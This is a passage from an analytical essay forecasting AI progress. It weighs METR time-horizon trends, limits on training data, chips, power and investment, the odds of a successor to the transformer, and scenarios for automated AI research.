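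OpenAI reports more favourable results from its own records. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on tasks half as long, so the length of task the agents could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

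A rough calculation suggests that Naam and OpenAI can both be right. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours and 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Each month's curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so the close match with Naam's 16 minutes may be luck. But the pattern is plausible, with the agents getting much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones.

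Some of those failures may have little to do with the model. Naam's figure for OpenAI already allows for vague or impossible requests and for broken tools, though nobody knows how common these problems are. If one task in ten fails for these reasons, no model can succeed more than 90% of the time, and the 80% horizon will be short however capable the model is. Researchers may also give the agents harder work as they improve, which would hold the success rate down.

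Naam's measure is more useful to a company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, while the 50% figure is more relevant when someone can easily check the result and try again. OpenAI's success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The models lag most in judgement. METR's November update includes tasks without a clear right answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised. Reinforcement learning needs a result that a computer can check quickly, which such tasks don't provide. However, a poor result at one date doesn't show how fast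 models are improving. It will take several more rounds of the same tasks to find out whether judgement is improving slowly or merely started from a low level.

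## Check whether data, chips, power and money can keep growing

Progress can slow even if the scaling law holds exactly, because the law only gives the improvement for a given increase in inputs. With an exponent of 0.154, increasing compute fivefold in a year removes 22% of the reducible loss, but doubling it removes only 10%. On a chart of the best models, the slower growth would look like falling returns. The AI100 panel's finding that scaling is running into constraints is about these inputs.

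The table gives the state of data, chips, power and money. It lists chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power.

| Input | Level | Growth | Nearest limit | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Usable stock of about 400 trillion tokens | Training sets grew 2.4 times a year to 2024 | Full use between 2026 and 2032 | 2024 |
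| Chips | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | New capacity grows 2.5 times a year | Memory chips, and one foundry in Taiwan | May and October 2026 |
| Power | 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025 | 2.2 times in 2025 | Grid connections and local opposition | April 2026 |
| Money | Nearly $1 trillion a year | About 70% a year | Cash flow of the largest companies | May and June 2026 |

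### How much public text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text and updated the figures in 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

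Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but training on the same text several times has the same effect as having three to five times as much. Adjusting for both leaves about 400 trillion tokens, because the two effects nearly cancel.

The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. If they kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would reach the size of the whole usable stock of text sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Training on that much text at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If companies train smaller models on more tokens per parameter, the date moves a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still gives the range of 2026 to 2032.

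Published training-set sizes have grown more slowly than the trend of 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would have grown to about 86 trillion in 2026, but DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. If growth returned to the trend from there, training sets would reach 400 trillion tokens in 2029. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their figures, and their training sets may be larger.

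Running out of text would gradually reduce the gains from extra compute. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model with 20 trillion parameters trained on 400 trillion tokens has a reducible loss of 0.021. If text stopped growing there and all further compute went into a larger model, the first tenfold increase in compute would remove 30% of the reducible loss, compared with 34% if text had grown too. The second would remove 19% of what remains, and the third 11%. These sizes are far beyond anything in the fit, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. On a chart of loss against compute, the scaling law would seem to be failing, even though loss would still be following the same formula, with the amount of text held fixed.

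### What can stand in for new text

Repetition is the best-measured substitute. The 2023 paper *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* fitted a formula for what repeated text is worth:

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are worth one pass over 10.6 times as much. More passes can't raise that above 16.4 times. The stock of 400 trillion tokens already includes a gain from repetition, so adding it again would count it twice.

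Models can write almost any quantity of text, known as synthetic data. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

The best-known worry about synthetic data is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. Suppose a fact appears once in every million tokens on average. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million tokens, and the next model trains on nothing else. There is a 37% chance that the new text omits the fact, in which case no later model in the chain can recover it. Rare material disappears first, and the output becomes less varied.

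Model collapse is a weak argument that progress is nearing a limit, because it depends on discarding the human text. According to Stanford HAI, later research found that models avoid collapse if real data stays in the training set. Mixing real and synthetic data can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Mixing therefore saves compute without raising the limit set by the supply of text. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had a narrow task.

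Developers can also get more out of the available text by selecting it carefully. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, which it considers comparable on several benchmarks to Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times larger. That description is generous, at least in mathematics, because in its chart of results on the 2025 AIME competition, Olmo 3 scores 78.1% and Grok 4 scores 92.7%, so the smaller model gets three times as many questions wrong.

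Laboratories train models to reason using automatically checked tasks, called training environments. These can replace human examples in mathematics, programming and games, but someone has to build them, and nobody has shown that they can teach the broad knowledge models get from pretraining.

Social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of private text, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using it would delay the exhaustion of training data by only a year and a half. Much of this text is also low quality, and using it would violate its writers' privacy.

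### Chips: the leading laboratories are outgrowing the supply

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips.

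The leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the world's total has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together then had 15% to 20% of the compute in operation. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, and they reach about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 80% in three years, at the end of 2028. Once they reach that share, they can grow only about as fast as chip production.

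Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing power of the largest single site doubled every seven months from August 2024, when Colossus 1 opened in Memphis. It estimates that the largest site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in the same city, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if the whole site trained one model for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, it would complete about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4.

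The sites under construction suggest a slower pace. The largest site was due to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and Meta's Hyperion was due to raise that record to 3.7 million in January 2028. That is a doubling every ten months, though growth could be faster if companies expand other sites before then.

Memory is the tightest part of the supply chain. AI chips work on data held in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold all its memory production for 2026. Two months later Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers to supply larger customers. New factories take years to build, so more spending can't relieve the shortage quickly. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading processors, so an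 interruption there would affect every AI laboratory at once.

The cost of renting a graphics chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which confirms that compute is scarce. But chip counts understate the growth in useful work, because software and chip design are improving too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

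### Power: a question of where and when

Stanford HAI estimates that the power capacity of the world's AI data centres grew from 13.5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, almost as much as New York state uses at its peak. Power capacity grew more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt.

In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. It expected power to be the most likely constraint, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Construction has since been faster than projected. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If power keeps doubling every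 ten months from that level, a site would pass 9 gigawatts in the spring of 2029, about a year earlier than projected.

Whether the pace can last depends more on local conditions than on national electricity supply. A developer needs a site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment. Anthropic is using five sites with different developers for its new data centres so that work can proceed in parallel.

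Local opposition is growing. Constantin reports that in November 2026 US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Companies can build elsewhere, but each rejection delays them. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each account for about a third of AI's power demand, and inference is easy to spread over many places, so developers don't need one enormous site for everything.

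### Money: one company's loans and everyone's cash flow

Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. In June, Epoch AI expected such spending by these four companies and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, the companies would have to pay for further growth with savings, borrowing or money from new shareholders.

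So far lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%.

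Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Anthropic is a favourable test case, because its revenue was growing faster than almost any company's ever had. Most of the financing also depended on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, suppliers that profit from the sale. If demand for AI fell, both would lose business just as lenders called on their guarantees.

The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It bases this on a discussion with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three companies that rent out chips. Both views can be right, because smaller companies without a Google or a Broadcom behind them find borrowing harder. The article also cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion.

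The longer-term limit is the size of the economy. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Spending would have to grow 4/1.49 = 2.7-fold a year for new compute to quadruple every year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, which is more than 6% of current world GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

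In August 2024, Epoch AI judged in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Such a run would take 40 times the compute Colossus 2 could supply in 100 days. At 2.5-fold growth a year, reaching that scale would take four years, so the end of 2030 is still possible. But to balance model size and training data, a run of that size would need about 800 trillion tokens, twice the usable stock of public text. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found continued growth feasible, and named a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

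### If spending stopped growing

Suppose companies keep buying chips but spend the same amount every year. If hardware improved 1.4-fold a year, as forecasters often assume, growth in training compute would eventually fall from 5 times to 1.4 times a year. The yearly gain from scaling, measured in logarithms, would be log 1.4 / log 5 = 21% of its former size. With Epoch AI's latest rate it would be

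log 1.49 / log 5 = 0.25

or about a quarter.

The fall would take several years, because new chips add to the ones already running. Suppose purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year when spending froze. If no chips wore out, the total stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. A company could also hide the slowdown for a while by moving chips from inference to training.

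Better methods would continue to add to effective compute, but researchers need compute to test new methods. The result therefore depends on how far a freeze would slow their work:

| Case | Compute, per year | Methods, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 10 months |
| Spending frozen, methods unaffected | 1.49 times | 3 times | 4.5 times | 18 months |
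| Spending frozen, methods slow in proportion | 1.49 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 41 months |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for the last case. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and methods improve only through experiments that use compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon (both measured in logarithms). Adding human researchers to the model reduces this slowdown only slightly, from 50% to 45%.

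They checked the model's link between compute and time horizon on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, although the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. This supports the link, but it doesn't test whether methods depend on compute, which is how the last two rows of the table differ.

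Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues expect this to delay models reaching a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. Both dates now look late. The best horizon was about 17 hours in April 2026, and if it doubles every four months, it will reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. Their estimate of the proportional slowdown is more useful than the dates.

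The model also assumes that AI systems can't speed up research without more compute. METR's rough guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up is evidence against that assumption. The most likely result of a freeze seems to be somewhere between the last two rows.

### Ord's forecast of a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord expects progress to slow even if spending doesn't freeze. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* he wrote that his predictions were "more about appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He saw room for roughly another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning before it cost as much as pretraining. He thought a further tenfold increase was possible after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a run of that size. He guessed that scaling would matter about half as much in future as it had before.

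He also warned that benchmarks could hide the slowdown, because companies can raise scores by spending more on inference and by training on skills that are easy to check.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that even if investment levels off as a share of the economy, effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years, enough for "continued immense growth in capabilities", because methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold. The arithmetic is right, but it describes the middle row of the table, where tenfold growth takes nearly twice as long as it does now. Most people would call that an appreciable slowdown, so the reply does more to rule out a standstill than to refute Ord. It also assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate with much less new compute.

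The better argument against Ord's date is that inputs are still growing. On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips that companies have already ordered will keep arriving through 2027. Ord also expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show one. A slowdown caused by slower growth in inputs looks more likely from 2028 or 2029, when the leading laboratories run out of chips to rent from other companies and need much higher revenue to support their spending.

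### Indicators to watch

The largest companies' stated plans for next year's capital spending are the most useful early sign. They come out months before the chips do, and the chips run for months before a model trained on them appears. Growth of 70% in spending and 49% in performance per dollar together give about a 2.5-fold increase, which matches the growth in new computing capacity. If the companies plan for 30% growth in spending, new capacity will grow only about 1.9-fold.

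Chip sales show whether the plans are turning into compute. One weak quarter means little, because customers often wait for the next generation of chips, but if sales less than doubled over a full year, that would clearly break the trend. Falling rental prices over the same period would suggest weak demand, while rising prices would suggest a supply shortage.

The gap between interest rates on guaranteed and unguaranteed loans shows how far lenders trust the laboratories themselves to repay. The dates on which large sites open are a better guide to power supply than the announced gigawatts. Technical reports from open developers such as DeepSeek sometimes include the number of tokens used to train a model and the number of passes made over the same text. If the number of passes rises well above four while the number of distinct tokens stays flat, text has become a real constraint.

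## Put scaling and new architectures into one forecast

If growth in chips and money slows in 2028 or 2029, AI progress will probably slow too. Published forecasts rarely test the popular claim that only a new architecture could prevent this. Models of AI progress mostly treat new ideas as part of a trend, and surveys leave each respondent to guess when those ideas will come.

### What existing forecasts assume about new ideas

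The AI Futures Project, which wrote the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed forecasts. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) predicts when an AI system could do all of a leading company's coding, a milestone called the automated coder. The model starts from a guess at the time horizon such a system would have, then calculates how much effective compute that horizon requires and when a company will have that much.

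This model has no separate term for a new architecture. It includes new ideas only through the growth of effective compute, which depends on researchers, compute for experiments and how much AI speeds up the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered in the same post whether new paradigms should instead have a yearly chance of changing the slope. He thought it plausible that current systems are weak at learning continuously and at learning from few examples, but he wasn't sure that either weakness had to be fixed before AI could greatly accelerate AI research.

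The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the project added two more methods for estimating the date. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo puts it at 2 today, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the date becomes spring 2030.

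The other method uses the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates, but they share a projection of effective compute and the same people chose their parameters, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development and that data improves in step with algorithms, so a shortage of data would make the predicted dates too early.

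The assumed shape of the time-horizon curve can matter more than any of this. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before, a single parameter in the AI Futures model, can move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Surveys make their assumptions less visible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey's strict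 definition of AGI requires a commercial system to beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute told panellists nothing about new architectures, so the experts' 2050 date could reflect a belief that breakthroughs are still needed or just the strict definition.

The panel's median expert expected a model to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on software tasks by 2030. During the survey, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. At the pace before 2024, seven months per doubling, closing that gap would take about ten months. The 2030 forecast therefore implies progress several times slower than that pace.

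AAAI (2025), a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked more directly about scaling. Of 475 researchers, 76% thought that adding compute and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* lists the respondents as 67% academic and 19% corporate, so only a small share came from the companies that do most of the scaling. The report's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Reasoning models appeared during that time, and respondents may have disagreed about whether they counted as a current approach.

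The published result also contains no date. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within five years, if she thinks the missing ideas will be found soon.

### Whether the trend can outlast one invention

METR's time-horizon trend begins in 2019, two years after the transformer appeared. The models that set its records were all transformers, as far as their makers have disclosed. Between March 2023 and April 2026, the longest horizon rose from 5 minutes to about 17 hours, nearly eight doublings, with no announced change of base architecture. This suggests the trend can continue without one.

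Sceptics can reply that the transformer was a one-time invention, that growth in compute has been drawing out its benefits ever since, and that the trend will end when that growth does. Whitfill and colleagues provide a mathematical version of the link to compute. With growth rates measured in logarithms, their model is

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of methods)

growth of methods = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

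γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. λ measures how much more progress comes from more experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As a result, slower growth in compute slows the horizon's growth in proportion. The delays are longer for more demanding goals. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, a one-month horizon at 80% success comes seven years later than it would on the simple trend.

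But in the model, new methods keep arriving as fast as experiments allow, so it doesn't describe a single invention reaching its limits. Slower compute growth would hold back any architecture in this way, including a new one.

A successor to the transformer could still make up for lost compute if its efficiency gain were large enough. Suppose training compute only doubles each year when it would otherwise have grown fivefold. After three years, the shortfall is a factor of (5/2)³, or about 16. A new architecture with a compute-equivalent gain of 16 would cover it, and estimates of the transformer's gain run from 7 to about 1,300. In the fourth year the shortfall grows by another factor of 2.5, so the new architecture's gain would have to grow with scale, or another improvement would have to follow.

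That other improvement need not be an architecture. *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026), by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes recent progress to larger base models, reasoning training, longer thinking, and software that lets models carry out multi-step tasks. It adds that new drivers of progress have arrived every couple of years. The article forecasts bottlenecks in investment and research staff around 2030, after which either AI will sustain its own progress or progress will slow.

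AI has progressed without a successor to the transformer while inputs grew, and if inputs stop growing, a successor is one of several things that could help. The claim that progress will slow unless a new architecture arrives is therefore wrong as stated.

### How likely a successor is

In the 14 years from 2012, when deep learning took off, to 2026, language modelling had one change of architecture on the scale of the move from the LSTM to the transformer. A forecaster can turn this into a probability by treating such changes as random events with a constant but unknown yearly rate. A Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point when almost nothing is known about a rate, amounts to adding half an event to the count. After n events in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is then

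(T / (T + t))^(n + ½)

With one event in 14 years, the chance of no event in the next five years is (14/19)^1.5 = 0.63, so the chance of at least one is 37%. That chance is 25% over three years and 55% over ten.

A single event says little about a rate. The 90% interval for the rate runs from one change every 80 years to one every three and a half, which puts the five-year chance anywhere between 6% and 75%. The answer also depends on what the forecaster counts:

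| What counts | Events | Years | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New architectures since 2012 | 1 | 14 | 25% | 37% |
| New architectures since the LSTM of 1997 | 1 | 29 | 14% | 21% |
| New architectures since the transformer | 0 | 9 | 13% | 20% |
| The transformer and reasoning training, since 2012 | 2 | 14 | 38% | 53% |

Starting in 2017 gives a low figure partly because it leaves out the only success. Counting reasoning training broadens the question to whether any change this large will come, which may be the better question for forecasting capability.

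A constant rate also leaves out the growth of research. If effort has grown by 20% a year since 2012 and continues to do so, the next five years will contain 1.6 times as much research as the past 14. If the chance of success is proportional to effort, the chance of a success in those five years rises from 37% to 76%. But on the same assumption, 87% of the research since 2012 came after the first five years, and it hasn't produced a successor to the transformer. If effort were all that mattered, the chance of the success coming in the first five years would have been only about one in eight. Either such ideas are getting harder to find, or most of the added effort has gone into improving the transformer. The narrowing of research topics since 2017 fits the second explanation, though the publication Transformer reports that billions of dollars are now going to researchers who doubt that scaled-up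 language models are enough.

The forecast should also allow for the delay between a paper and its effects. The transformer paper came out in 2017 and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. If the next change takes as long, any architecture behind the best models of late 2029 already exists, perhaps unpublished. No public candidate has shown a gain as large as the transformer's. For a forecaster who thinks nothing suitable is on the way, only new papers from the first two years of a five-year forecast would take effect in time, which lowers the chance to 18%. The delay may be shorter now, since Moonshot described the attention layers of Kimi K3 in a 2025 paper and released K3 in July 2026.

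The lack of a clear winner in small tests is weak evidence against a better architecture, because a design's advantage can depend on scale. Suppose a successor is as compute-efficient as the transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP, and its relative efficiency improves with scale as fast as the transformer's did against the LSTM. At 10¹⁸ FLOP it would need almost five times as much compute as the transformer to perform equally well, so a researcher would probably discard it. At 10²⁵ FLOP it would need only 1/45 as much.

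Forethought describes such innovations as coming in pools that open up as compute grows. At today's compute budgets, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so someone would find the transformer sooner or later. If this is right, a successor is more likely while compute keeps growing and less likely after that growth stalls, which is when sceptics say the field will need one. Forethought also warns that past pools are a poor guide to the next one, which may contain more or less than they suggest.

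Some of these adjustments raise the five-year estimate of 37% and others lower it, but none is precise enough to justify moving far from it. The estimate is a starting point, and anyone with private knowledge of a laboratory's experiments should not rely on it.

### What automated research could change

AI systems that do AI research might find the next architecture themselves. According to Marcus in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Altman is betting on another change as large as the transformer and said he would look for it with AI's help, though he did not claim to have found one.

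The strongest version of this idea is a feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that a system able to run the whole process of AI development would quickly build a better system, which would in turn build an even better one. Sceptics often object that this process would run short of hardware.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each gain in AI now leads to a further gain 10% to 20% as large, so automated research would increase progress by 11% to 25% in total. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a larger effect there, since it attributed most of a near-doubling in pace to AI's help with research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also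 finds runaway growth harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. It argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time would require the time for each trip around the loop to fall rapidly towards zero.

Neither argument rules out a new architecture, because automated research could speed up the search for one even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. If automated research doubled the yearly rate of discovery, the chance of finding a new architecture within five years would rise from 37% to 55%, and tripling the rate would raise it to 66%.

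How far the rate could rise depends on compute. AI agents can write code for thousands of small experiments, but a test at 10²⁴ FLOP needs the same amount of compute whether a person or an AI designs it. Faster coding helps little with ideas that only show their value at that scale. So at first, automated research will probably do more to improve the transformer than to replace it. Kokotajlo expects this stage to be short, with new paradigms arriving soon after research accelerates.

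### An example with three scenarios

The numbers in this example are illustrative. It covers three years and starts from the 17-hour horizon of April 2026.

| Scenario | Weight | Doublings of the horizon | Months per doubling | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend holds | 50% | 9 | 4 | About 4 working years |
| Inputs slow | 35% | 5 | 7 | About 3 working months |
| A new architecture arrives | 15% | 12 | 3 | About 35 working years |

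The weight on a new architecture is below the three-year base rate of 25% because the design also has to reach the best models in time to raise the average over the period. The expected number of doublings is

0.50 × 9 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.15 × 12 = 8.05

which corresponds to a horizon of about 27 working months. A forecaster should average the doublings here, and shouldn't average the horizons. The average horizon is 882 times the starting one, and 70% of that comes from the scenario with a weight of 15%.

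The next table changes one weight at a time and keeps the other two in proportion.

| Change | Expected doublings |
|---|---|
| No chance of a new architecture | 7.4 |
| 30% chance of a new architecture | 8.7 |
| 10% chance that inputs slow | 9.2 |
| 60% chance that inputs slow | 6.9 |

Changing either probability by ten percentage points changes the forecast by a little under half a doubling. The probability of slower inputs matters more because it is less certain. Reasonable people could put it at 10% or 60%, while base rates imply that the chance of a new architecture within three years is below 40%.

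The date of the slowdown matters about as much. The example assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months from the start. If the current pace continues for two years first, the scenario produces 7.7 doublings, and the overall expectation rises from 8 to 9. A forecaster who expects inputs to slow in 2029 should use a figure like this one.

In Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of models from the same family, ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, three extra doublings from a new architecture would require a compute-equivalent gain of about 100. That is possible if the successor's lead grows with scale, but a gain of 7, the lower estimate for the transformer, would add only 1.3 doublings. The expected number of doublings would then be 7.8, so even a large error in the estimate of three extra doublings changes the result little.

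The same check supports the trend scenario less well. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and each tenfold increase multiplies the horizon by 2.8, the horizon becomes 3.4 times as long each year. That gives about five doublings in three years, as in the slow scenario. The recent pace must have had another source, most likely the rapid growth of reasoning training. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, so from now on it can grow only as fast as the total.

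Kokotajlo made this argument in December 2025, when he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The capabilities index shows no sign of a slowdown so far. Still, the time horizon's growth could slow to doubling every seven months again even if every chip arrives on schedule. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously should give the middle scenario more than 35%.

### Mistakes that change the result

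The time-horizon trend already includes the changes companies made to their models, such as mixtures of experts and forms of attention that use less compute. Adding extra progress to the forecast for more changes of this kind would count them twice, which is an easy mistake to make. Only a change larger than those in the trend needs its own scenario.

Forecasts of effective compute can also count new architectures twice. The common estimate that methods improve threefold a year includes the transformer, which Ho and colleagues credited with about a fifth of the progress. Without the transformer, the rate is 3^0.8, or about 2.4 times a year. A forecaster who gives new architectures their own term should use this lower rate for all other improvements in methods.

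AGI could need a breakthrough and still arrive soon, though people also read "a breakthrough is needed" as "it is far off". In the post on Altman's bet, Marcus treats Altman's remark about a new architecture as a concession that scaling has failed. But Altman was also predicting that someone would find that architecture, so the remark could justify a shorter forecast. If AGI needs one change as large as the transformer, the base rate gives a 37% chance of getting it within five years. If it needs two, the chance falls to 12%. Sceptics would therefore make a stronger case by arguing that several separate ideas are missing, rather than one.

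The third mistake is to treat a saturated test as evidence of a plateau. Before concluding that progress has stopped, a forecaster should check how the same models scored on a harder test.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Marcus's 2022 essay is hard to judge because its main warning, that the scaling laws might not last, had no date. Its title suggested that progress was about to stall, and that forecast was wrong, since GPT-4 appeared a year later. Marcus was closer to right in expecting that larger pretraining runs would not be enough, though the missing part arrived within three years and ran on transformers.

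Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, predicted that extra thinking time would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers. That prediction has held up fairly well, since models still do worst at open-ended judgement. He also expected a "major correction" in AI investment, "possibly soon", but spending has grown by more than half each year since.

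Reports in November 2024 that scaling had hit a wall correctly described a shift at OpenAI away from larger pretraining runs. People who inferred that progress would slow were wrong. The index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

Claims about what language models can never learn have a worse record. According to 80,000 Hours, LeCun said in 2022 that no text explained what happens to an object when someone pushes the table it is on, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 answered the question easily the following year.

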